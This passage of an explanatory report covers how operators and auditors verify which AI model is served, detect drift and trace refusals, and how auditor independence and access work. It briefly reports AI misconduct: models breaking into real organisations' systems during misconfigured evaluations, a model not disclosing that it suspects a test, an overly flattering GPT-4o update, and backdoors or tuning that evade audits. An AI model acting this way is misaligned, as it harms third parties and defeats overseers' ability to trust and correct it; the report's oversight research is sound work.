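OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main", while its interface offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not connect the two. Of the nine developers, only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, but only in part, because some of its figures are the highest from several internal versions. These findings cover only what developers publish, and a developer with poor public documentation may keep good records internally. Checking from outside also carries a contractual risk, since six of the nine have terms that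 forbid benchmarking or that they could use to stop it.

#### The same version with different refusal rates

A version identifier is only the provider's claim. The paper *the name is not the model* describes a June 2026 test that sent 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both directly and through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to various hosts. Eleven AI judges found that the model complied with 12% of them through Google and 57% through OpenRouter. Of two routes within OpenRouter that reported the same dated version, one accepted about 27% of the requests and the other only a few percent. Over twelve days, the acceptance rate for that dated version on OpenRouter also fell from 57% to 19%.

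The test covered one model and one router, with a system prompt that urged the model to be as helpful as possible. Also, 36 of the 100 decisions flipped between two runs three days apart, although the total stayed at 57. The large gap between routes is therefore better evidence than any single answer.

The author thinks a hidden prompt or policy is a more likely explanation than a difference in weights. On one route, the model sometimes justified a refusal by citing a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the author's prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or it may have come from someone else's hidden prompt. Turning off the content filters that Google lets customers control made almost no difference.

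### Monitoring for drift

Changes to a model may go unannounced, so an operator has to watch for them. Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test to detect whether a provider has steered a model's answers on a sensitive topic. The test needs only black-box access.

1. Write a few open questions on the topic and keep them fixed. Kröger and Barkett used five per topic.
2. Ask each question several times at the time of the audit, and again later.
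3. Convert every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Average the old embeddings and the new ones, and measure how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, mix the old and new answers, split them at random into two groups, and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.

The last step is a *permutation test*. If *s* is the real similarity between old and new answers, then

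p = shuffles with a similarity of *s* or lower ÷ all shuffles.

If p is below 0.05, the old and new answers differ more than chance would usually explain, and the operator should investigate.

Kröger and Barkett tested the method by changing system prompts themselves, for instance by telling a model to believe a political conspiracy theory but not to mention it. Across all experiments, the method detected 444 of 454 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed. It also worked with Grok 4's long, real system prompt, though they tried only one altered version of it.

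The method assumes that the weights have not changed, so a shift in the answers points to steering by other means. An operator using a live interface can't assume this. With suitable questions, the test might have detected both the Grok change and the GPT-4o update, but it couldn't have distinguished between them. Harmless changes can also trigger the test. Earlier research found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. Frequent testing adds false alarms. An operator that checks ten topics every week at the 0.05 threshold runs 520 tests a year and should expect about 26 alarms even if nothing changes.

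Refusals allow a simpler measure. *RADE* (2026) recommends keeping a permanent set of test requests and recording the type of outcome for each, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. If g*ₜ*(x) is the outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*, the drift between two versions is

D = Pr[g*ₜ*(x) ≠ g*ₜ*₊₁(x)],

or the share of requests whose outcome changes. Suppose a pharmacy keeps 400 requests and 20 of them have different outcomes after an update, so D is 5%. The pharmacy should compare this with two runs of the old version. If those differed on 18 requests, random variation could explain nearly all of the 20. But if all 20 are new refusals about insulin, the pharmacy has a problem that the average hides.

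D doesn't measure changes in the content of answers, so a model that starts giving slanted answers without refusing anything would score zero. The embedding test can detect some of these cases. *RADE* also recommends adding new requests at each update.

Operators could once reduce random variation by setting the model's temperature to zero. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models and two Claude models it tested rejected that setting, while the Gemini models accepted it and ignored it. Repeating each prompt is a weak substitute, because even after five identical answers, the chance of a different answer on each run could still be as high as 45% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The researchers ran each prompt only five times a day because of cost, and their tests of commercial models still cost $1,291.

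### Proving which model is being served

Monitoring can show that behaviour has changed, but an operator would prefer proof that the audited model is still running. The easiest evidence to obtain is a version identifier. OpenAI's older interface returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, and OpenAI advised operators to treat a new value as a sign that the underlying system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints over two months, using the same prompt and settings. The most stable dated snapshot returned 37 different values, and the alias gpt-4.1 returned 223.

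An operator who repeated an audit for every new value would never finish. Many values may reflect changes in hardware or serving software that hardly affect the answers, but an operator can't tell which ones matter. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface.

A *cryptographic hash*, a short string computed from a file, is stronger evidence because changing a single number in the weights changes the hash. An operator who holds the weights can compute one with little computation. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an auditor can check later that the same files are in use.

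A developer can also use hashes without releasing its weights. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that a company's internal auditors use cryptographic checks to confirm that the company deployed the version it evaluated. The operator would still have to trust the company's report.

A hash of the weights doesn't cover other parts of the deployment, such as the prompt and the serving software. If a hidden prompt caused the gap between the Gemini routes, the hashes on both could have been identical. The way a server groups requests can also change a model's behaviour, because processing several at once slightly alters the arithmetic. Kadadekar (2026) retested 55 borderline cases that seemed prone to flip between refusing and answering. With ordinary serving software, 22 flipped, and with a setting that removes the effect of grouping, none did.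 A related test found no overall effect, though it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points.

*Attested hardware* can cover more of the served model. The provider runs the model in a protected part of the processor and commits at the start to particular weights and settings. The hardware then signs each answer, and the operator can check the signature against a report of what is running. If the provider includes its hidden prompt and filters in the commitment, changing them also changes the report.

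Ristea and Mavroudis think attestation would defend against both routine updates and deliberate concealment, but it needs suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key management system that AI services don't yet have. It also requires the provider's cooperation, and fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system. Zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a model with a given hash produced an answer without revealing the model, are still being researched. Either method would prove only that the model is the same one that was audited, so a backdoor the auditor missed would pass every check.

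#### Statistical tests of identity

An operator can test a model's identity without the provider's help by comparing its answers with trusted ones. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collects answers to the same prompts from a reference model, P, and from the interface, Q, and estimates the distance between them:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖average of φ(y) under P − average of φ(y) under Q‖²,

where φ turns an answer *y* into a list of numbers. In one version, the distance depends on how many characters or tokens differ between answers, position by position. If answers differ much more between the two sources than within each, the interface is probably serving something else.

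*DiFR* (2025) describes a second test, which takes one answer per prompt from the interface and about 100 from a reference model on the auditor's own computer. It then ranks the interface's answer among the reference answers by the probability the reference model gives each one. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly if the models are the same. The test requires the reference model's internal probabilities, so it suits open-weight models. For a closed model, the auditor can save a large sample of answers during the audit and use the first test later.

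Ordinary differences between servers make these tests harder to interpret. *KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge, and the results stayed stable for seven weeks on all 16 models tested. It also flagged one host's version of DeepSeek-V3.2, which behaved differently than its stated precision would suggest. That finding could help an operator choose a host, but it doesn't show that the host substituted another model.

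Tests designed to tell models apart can also miss a small change to a single model, such as a new refusal on one subject. A provider that recognises the test prompts could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some prompts secret and sending them from ordinary accounts.

### When to repeat the audit

An operator that holds static weights can confirm that it has the audited model much more easily than one using a live interface. The Department of War holds static weights for Claude Gov, as does any company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Findings about the weights remain valid until the operator replaces them, and a hash can confirm that the weights are unchanged. This would not be true of a model that kept learning while in use, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment,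 Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out.

Operators who hold the weights can still invalidate an audit, most easily by compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) tested compressed versions of several open-weight models. They still refused harmful requests and passed multiple-choice tests for bias, but an AI judge found stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers to open questions. Ferrara is less sure that more compression means more bias, and the rate stayed between about 24% and 27% across the compression levels. The result is better evidence that refusal and multiple-choice tests miss stereotyped answers than that compression causes them. The auditor should still test the compressed version if customers will use it, and should measure its precision, because the usual labels understated the compression by a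 factor of 3 to 14.

An operator using a live interface should request a dated snapshot if the developer offers one, and ask for notice of changes to filters and hidden prompts. A model that passed an audit may not pass again after an update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, from theory and experiments, that black-box tests can't guarantee a model's behaviour after it is updated.

| Event | Operator holding the weights | Operator using a live interface |
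|---|---|---|
| New model version | Full audit before installing it | Full audit before switching, or immediately if the old version has gone |
| Compressed weights | Repeat the tests on the compressed version | Rely on monitoring, since the host may not disclose it |
| Developer changes a prompt or filter | No effect, unless the operator installs the change | Repeat the configuration grid |
| Operator changes its own prompt or tools | Retest the behaviours affected | Retest the behaviours affected |
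| Move to another host | Check the hash and run a short test | Repeat the configuration grid |
| No known change | Check the hash occasionally | Run fixed prompts every week and a full audit on a regular schedule |

Developers could spare operators some of this work by disclosing more. Abraham and Bucknall propose a full re-evaluation after a large change in abilities or refusals, or when a new dangerous capability appears. A smaller but measurable drift would require updated documentation, and any change to prompts, filters, routing or tools would require notice within a fixed period. They haven't settled the thresholds, and they expect developers to resist the extra cost and scrutiny.

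Operators also need their own records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends logging which approved model version ran in each deployment, when and where it ran, and which version of the surrounding application called it. Such a log at the CDC would show whether the version of Claude changed when the refusals stopped.

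## What makes an auditor trustworthy

An operator that commissions an audit usually can't check the work. For example, a hospital might hire an auditor to find out why its assistant won't discuss overdoses because its own staff can't test earlier checkpoints with the filters off. The hospital therefore has to judge the auditor rather than the work, and it can use the ways audits go wrong to decide what to look for.

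### Who selects and pays the auditor

In many industries, the audited firm picks and pays its auditor. An auditor known to be lenient then gets more work, and one who reports bad news may not be hired again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test a way to avoid this conflict of interest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

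Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to file yearly audits since 1996, under rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed suitable degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. This implies that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

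The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things.

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *back-checks*.
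4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the researchers also ran back-checks at plants still under the old system, without telling the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Pollution at the plants they audited fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

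Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. An operator that looked only at a firm's reputation would have missed this difference.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor who expected back-checks could still profit from a reputation for leniency. Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have been enough, because it added an average of 21,000 rupees per audit, while doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more.

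#### What carries over to AI

AI audits have almost the same conflict of interest, since a developer that pays for an audit can hire someone else next time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits for the leading AI developers. They want auditors' fees not to depend on the findings, but they accept that an auditor might still soften a report in the hope of future work. They would prefer payment models that don't make auditors depend on the firms they audit. A central fund like Gujarat's is one option, but someone would have to collect the money and decide which auditors receive it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats these as separate design problems.

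Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy in AI because few organisations can trace a refusal through a large model's training, while Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. AI developers can also usually refuse an audit, whereas the regulator in Gujarat could close a plant that didn't file one. Even so, about three in ten plants there filed none.

Back-checking an AI audit is harder still, because two good auditors can write different prompts and honestly reach different results, as they did when Slater and colleagues gave auditors different things to read. In Gujarat, the auditor and the back-checker measured the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings pointed to a bad audit.

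The Gujarat auditors also knew how to measure pollution and often chose not to. An honest, diligent AI auditor may still miss a hidden behaviour, and better incentives won't fix that.

### Competence that someone has measured

In this invented example, one in five models of a certain kind has a hidden constraint, such as a trained refusal that the developer hasn't disclosed. Auditors A and B each examine 1,000 of these models. A finds 60% of the hidden constraints and B finds 95%. Both raise a false alarm on 10% of the models without a hidden constraint.

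| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden constraint found | 120 | 190 |
| Hidden constraint missed | 80 | 10 |
| Nothing hidden, clean report | 720 | 720 |
| Nothing hidden, false alarm | 80 | 80 |
| Chance of a hidden constraint despite a clean report | 80/800 = 10% | 10/730 = 1.4% |
| Chance that a reported constraint is real | 120/200 = 60% | 190/270 = 70% |

The earlier formula for a clean result, with *h* for the operator's first estimate and *d* for the detection rate, needs one more term for the false alarm rate, *f*:

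h(1 − d) ÷ [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − f)].

A clean report from A lowers the operator's estimate that a constraint exists from 20% to 10%, and one from B lowers it to nearly zero. But an operator shouldn't drop a supplier based on B's report alone, because 30% of the constraints B reports don't exist. If B cut its false alarm rate to 2%, that share would fall to about 8%.

The operator can't tell A from B by reading their reports, which may look equally thorough. Someone has to score the auditors on models with known planted behaviours, mixed with models that have none. With twenty planted models and a pass mark of 17, B would pass about 98% of the time and A less than 2%. Twenty clean models would be a weaker test for false alarms, since an auditor who raised none could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

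Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman that proposes a similar check, where an employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need this in Gujarat because pollution varied enough on its own. In AI audits, planting a behaviour is one of the few ways to know the right answer in advance.

The score is only useful if the planted behaviours resemble the ones operators worry about. In AuditBench, even the way a model had learned its behaviour changed how well the tools worked. The auditor shouldn't know which jobs are tests, or it may put its best people on them. The score should also cover whether the auditor correctly traces each behaviour to training or to the operator.

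Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would expose careless work, but two auditors who use the same weak method can agree and both be wrong. They also propose an accreditation scheme with specialist endorsements, for example in biosecurity. A test with planted behaviours would fit naturally into that scheme.

### Access that matches the claim

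An honest and skilled auditor can still certify more than it has examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, a wrong conclusion about a whole system or company drawn from a part of it. A developer may run many versions of a model, some with different safeguards for particular customers, and an auditor who tests only the best-known version may describe it accurately but mislead people who use the others. An auditor who had tested only commercial Claude, for example, could not have vouched for Claude Gov.

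An auditor who has used only a developer's ordinary interface can certify that the model kept refusing a request under 40 different system prompts, but not that training produced the refusal. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list what the auditor left out and why, including any access the developer denied. If a developer denies access without a good reason, they think the auditor should count that against the developer, as financial auditors do.

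The need for deep access conflicts with independence, because that access usually depends on the developer's goodwill. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to developers' internal ones, for use "where appropriate". Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, expects tighter security to make access harder to get.

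An auditor that refuses payment may still depend on developers for access. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, and any of them could withdraw these. METR has still published unfavourable findings. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that METR is trustworthy, and to some extent that Anthropic is, but a developer that expected worse findings might never have invited an auditor in.

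With a legal right of access, auditors would not have to rely on a developer's goodwill. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning organisation, welcomed a draft EU rule under which evaluators could examine a model's weights and hosting infrastructure and have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Only the European Commission would hold this power, so a bank or a hospital would benefit only if the Commission investigated its kind of problem and shared the results.

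A large buyer can also write its auditor's access into the purchase contract, and it has the most leverage before signing. White House guidance discourages US agencies from writing access to a model's weights into their contracts.

### A stake in which constraints are found

A financial auditor is mostly under pressure to report that all is well. An auditor who traces the cause of a refusal faces more varied pressures, because each possible answer makes a different party responsible. The developer would prefer the cause to be the operator's system prompt. A consultancy that rewrites prompts benefits if the refusal is a default, because it can sell a prompt that changes it, while a firm that retrains open-weight models benefits if the refusal is in the weights. An agency suing its supplier may hope the auditor finds a deliberate restriction.

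Auditors with a stake in the result can get the answer they want without lying, by stopping their tests once the results suit them. For example, a prompt consultancy that finds one instruction that lowers refusals from 95% to 70% might stop there, call the behaviour a default, and quote a price for changing it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend *pre-registration*, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and criteria before seeing any results. This makes it harder to fit the criteria to the results. For a refusal, the auditor might commit to calling the behaviour training-derived only if the refusal rate stays above 90% under every permissive prompt and falls below 20% when the weights change. The auditor would report anything in between as unresolved.

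Brundage and colleagues also want auditing firms to keep audits strictly separate from consulting, publish their conflicts of interest, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. But many of the people who understand these models best have worked for the developers or own shares in them, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they propose that a lead auditor should own no direct stake in the company, while others on the team may take part if they disclose theirs. A recent employee could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

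Financial auditing rules often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audits only five AI developers, each paying the same amount, gets 20% of its income from each. Auditors could lower that share by taking other kinds of client, or regulators could set a higher limit for AI auditing and accept some extra risk.

A finding that goes against the auditor's interest deserves more weight. In the California case, the government had a strong incentive to report tampering, so bias can't easily explain why it reported none, though the audit may have been too weak to detect any.

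### Publishing results and keeping secrets

If a developer can choose which audits to publish, the published audits can mislead even when the auditors are good. Suppose a developer commissions five audits of a model that has a hidden constraint, and each independently has a 60% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one audit misses the constraint is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The developer can then publish only that audit.

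This is a realistic worry. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments take place under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, that developers can influence what gets published and when, and that the public sometimes doesn't learn who the evaluator was. A public register that listed each audit before it began would let an operator see that four reports were missing.

Auditors can't publish everything, because a full report might help someone steal a model or evade its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, while everyone else would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions. The company could correct factual errors before publication and have its objections recorded, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about what to redact.

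An operator would get the summary, which might not mention the refusal the operator cares about. But the answer the operator needs is short and rarely secret. For example, a hospital told that "the weights cause this refusal, and no filter is involved" would know what to do next, and the statement would reveal little to an attacker.

Protecting secrets can also weaken an audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists precautions for evaluators who work inside a developer, including company-managed devices, escorted access and rules on who stores or deletes their notes. It warns that too much control over access, notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence. If the developer can delete the notes, nobody can later check whether the published summary matches them. A third party could hold a copy that neither side could open without permission, which would protect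 the secrets and preserve the record.

The auditor also needs to protect its test prompts, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on the prompts without the auditor's consent. Technology may eventually make this promise unnecessary. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on evaluations inside protected hardware, where neither side sees the other's material. So far they have tried this only on small systems that no customer uses.

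### Liability for error

An auditor who loses nothing by being wrong has less reason to be careful. If the auditor tells a hospital that a refusal comes from the model's weights when a filter caused it, the hospital may spend months replacing the model when changing the settings would have been enough.

Penalties work only if someone detects the errors. The Gujarat regulator could always strike off dishonest auditors, but the threat did little to stop them before the back-checks began.

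Heavy penalties also have drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors are usually much smaller than the developers they examine, so an auditor facing ruinous damages might sensibly turn down the riskiest models, which most need an audit. A developer might also sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. Brundage and colleagues favour a *safe harbour*, legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They would limit it carefully so that victims of a harmful model can still hold the developer or the auditor liable.

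The law would also have to distinguish negligence from ordinary misses. Auditor B misses one hidden constraint in 20 when working properly. If it had to pay for every miss, it would be safest reporting a possible constraint in almost every model, which would make its warnings worthless. It makes more sense to hold auditors liable for claiming tests they didn't run, or for concealing failed runs or a conflict of interest, and to use accreditation to exclude those with poor detection rates. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

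### Assurance levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much checking the auditor did. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) for audits of leading developers, with very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off | Any intentional concealment; practices that differ from the paperwork | $300,000–600,000 |
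| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; all safeguards removable; samples of training data and logs; staff interviews | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
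| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already do AAL-1 audits and might manage AAL-2 by mid-2026. They expected the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, and only with significant investment.

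An AAL-1 audit would be surprisingly useful to an operator with an unexplained refusal. Its auditors can switch filters off and compare several versions of a model, which an ordinary customer can't do. They would still rely heavily on what the developer told them, including which version they were testing. At AAL-2, auditors would also check that the audited model matches the deployed one. Few hospitals could afford either audit, so most operators would depend on audits commissioned for all of a developer's customers, which might not cover their subject.

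The Department of War's fear of a poisoned update concerns deliberate deception by the developer, which only the top two levels aim to catch. Under this scheme, no audit available when the department dropped Claude in February 2026 could have ruled out such deception.

The independence requirements also get stricter with each level. AAL-1 requires only standard disclosures of conflicts of interest, AAL-2 adds waiting periods and a spread of clients, and someone other than the developer has to pay only from AAL-3 upwards. The Gujarat results are a reason to doubt this order. The audits there were short and technically simple, and auditors paid by the plants still falsified them. An auditor at AAL-1 accepts much of what the developer says without checking it, so a financial incentive to avoid awkward questions could do a lot of damage.

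### The AEF-1 conditions

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, an evaluator's pay must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators should be free to choose their own methods and decide what counts as success or failure. They should also state who they are, what they examined, and what limits the developer placed on their access and on publication.

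These conditions directly address an auditor's stake in the result, but they address access and publication more weakly. Disclosing a limit doesn't remove it, though an operator who reads that the developer could veto publication knows to ask whether other audits exist. The conditions would still let a developer choose and pay its evaluator, the same arrangement that led to the problems in Gujarat.

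Brundage and colleagues define their levels by time, access and methods, and AEF-1 as they describe it concerns independence and disclosure. Neither the levels nor AEF-1 gives the operator a detection rate. Either Auditor A or Auditor B could have produced an AAL-2 report that met all these conditions. Whoever accredits auditors could provide detection rates by testing auditors on planted models before accrediting them, publishing the scores, and repeating the test without warning.

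## Which bodies could carry out the audits

An operator that cannot explain a model's refusal could ask the developer, its own staff, a government institute or an outside auditor to investigate. The developer has the training records and the operator has the refused requests, but both have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. Governments and outside auditors can be more neutral, but most of them have only the access that developers grant them.

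### Developers

A developer can trace a refusal to its source faster than anyone else, because it controls the filters and has the checkpoints and training data. But it would rather find the fault in the operator's system prompt than in its own training. It also decides what to publish, and nobody outside has measured how often its tests detect what they are designed to detect.

Developers have a better record than those incentives suggest. The system cards they publish with new models often include awkward results, such as Anthropic's admission that Mythos 5 doesn't always say when it suspects a test. But the cards concentrate on what the developer thinks matters for a release, such as dangerous abilities or deception, so a hospital trying to explain a refusal by its model will seldom find that refusal in one. Developers can also miss obvious faults, as OpenAI did when it released an update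 that made GPT-4o too flattering and users were the first to notice.

Some developers have also lost track of what their tests were connected to. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions testing incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as far back as April.

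An auditor who wrongly believes a test is sealed off is mistaken about the configuration being tested. A similar mistake could leave a filter running in a test meant to exclude it, and the auditor would then attribute the filter's refusals to the model's weights. An outside auditor could easily make this mistake, since it would probably rely on the developer to say which components were switched on.

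### Operators

An operator usually has only black-box access to the model, but it starts with material that no other auditor has: its own system prompt, its logs and its customers' actual requests. If a pharmacy's assistant began refusing questions about insulin on a Tuesday, the pharmacy could use its logs to confirm the change and check whether anyone had edited the system prompt the day before.

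Operators want a model that does their work, so they are quick to notice needless refusals but may be slow to notice an answer that should have been a refusal. The staff who investigate the system prompt may also have written it.

As an operator in 2025, the CDC could see that Claude was refusing its staff's prompts, but it needed Anthropic and outside partners to fix the problem. The Department of War was better placed because it could test each new model before deploying it.

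### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are publicly funded to test advanced models, so developers can't reward them for leniency with more paid work. Developers can still cooperate less with later tests after an unfavourable result.

In November 2024 the UK institute and CAISI's predecessor published the results of their joint pre-release test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, routinely worked. This finding is useful to a government worried about misuse, but it doesn't help an operator dealing with a needless refusal, because a test of how easily safeguards fail doesn't show where they block too much.

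CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking was closer to what an operator needs, because it found a political slant that depended on the language of the request. The model's weights are public, so CAISI didn't need the developer's permission and anyone can repeat the test.

The US government has since asked for earlier access. In June 2026 President Trump signed a cybersecurity-focused executive order that asks for a month with advanced models before their release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). A month is barely enough for the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, which takes between a few weeks and a few months. Because the order prioritises cybersecurity, testers are unlikely to spend any of that month on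 other behaviours, such as how a model answers questions about insulin.

### When the government is also the customer

The US government buys AI models, makes rules for the companies that train them, and employs people to test them. There is a good case for combining these roles. The government can have its own analysts write realistic prompts for intelligence analysis, which an auditor without security clearance can't do. It can also make auditors' access a condition of a contract, or require it by law. A finding made for one agency can also help others. If CAISI had traced the CDC's refusals to a filter, every public health department using the same product could have asked for the same fix.

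The argument against using government departments as auditors is that their relationship with the supplier gives them a reason to prefer a particular result. A department in a contract dispute with its supplier, as the Department of War was with Anthropic, would benefit from evidence that the model was deliberately restricted, while a department that already depends on the model would be embarrassed by it. Outside readers may not know which motive was stronger, and so can't correct for it.

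A government may also set the standard it tests against. A presidential order requires US agencies to buy politically neutral models, and the president's own policies are among the subjects those models discuss. If his administration also ran the tests for slant, it would be deciding what counts as a neutral answer about itself. The US government also has an interest in Chinese models looking bad, though this matters less in the Kimi case because a sceptic can download the weights and check.

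Developers might also be less candid with government officials. Anthropic's engineers would probably explain a strange refusal more freely to a researcher than to an official whose colleagues could use the explanation to exclude the company from federal work.

CAISI is somewhat separate from the Department of War because it belongs to the Commerce Department, but both departments answer to the same president. University researchers could provide stronger protection by repeating a random sample of the government's audits, as independent engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Without such a check, an operator can reasonably trust a government institute's audit of an ordinary refusal by a bank's AI model, but should be wary when the government is a party to the dispute.

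### METR and other outside auditors

Until recently, outside auditors mostly visited developers for a single assessment. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host evaluators for longer periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from the non-profit METR had begun to receive "employee-like access".

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these redactions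 in public without revealing what they cover.

METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None yet |
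| Third | Roughly an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

For tracing a refusal, the ban on seeing customer data matters more than the ban on seeing the model's architecture. An auditor can compare two checkpoints without knowing how the developer designed the network, but it can't investigate a hospital's failed prompts if it isn't allowed to see them. The hospital could send the prompts directly to METR, but METR would have to agree to look at them, and its job at Anthropic is to assess risks rather than answer customers' questions.

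Security specialists disagreed about how useful the arrangement is. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called it exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that keeping up with the internal documents would take most of their time. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot.

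Krell is probably right about the workload, but six people could still trace a few well-chosen refusals. A more lasting problem is who appoints them. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't ask them to leave. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's monitoring in March is some reassurance that it will report bad news, and the terms it obtained in October are better than those Reuters had described.

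Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on tests that include whether models behave as intended. Of Anthropic's partnerships, this one comes closest to addressing an operator's question, since an accidental refusal is behaviour the developer didn't intend. But the work is at an early stage, and Faculty has more limited access and publication rights than METR. An operator should also ask whether a consultancy doing such work sells AI systems built on the models it tests.

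### Illinois and its yearly audits

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law, often called SB 315, covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year.

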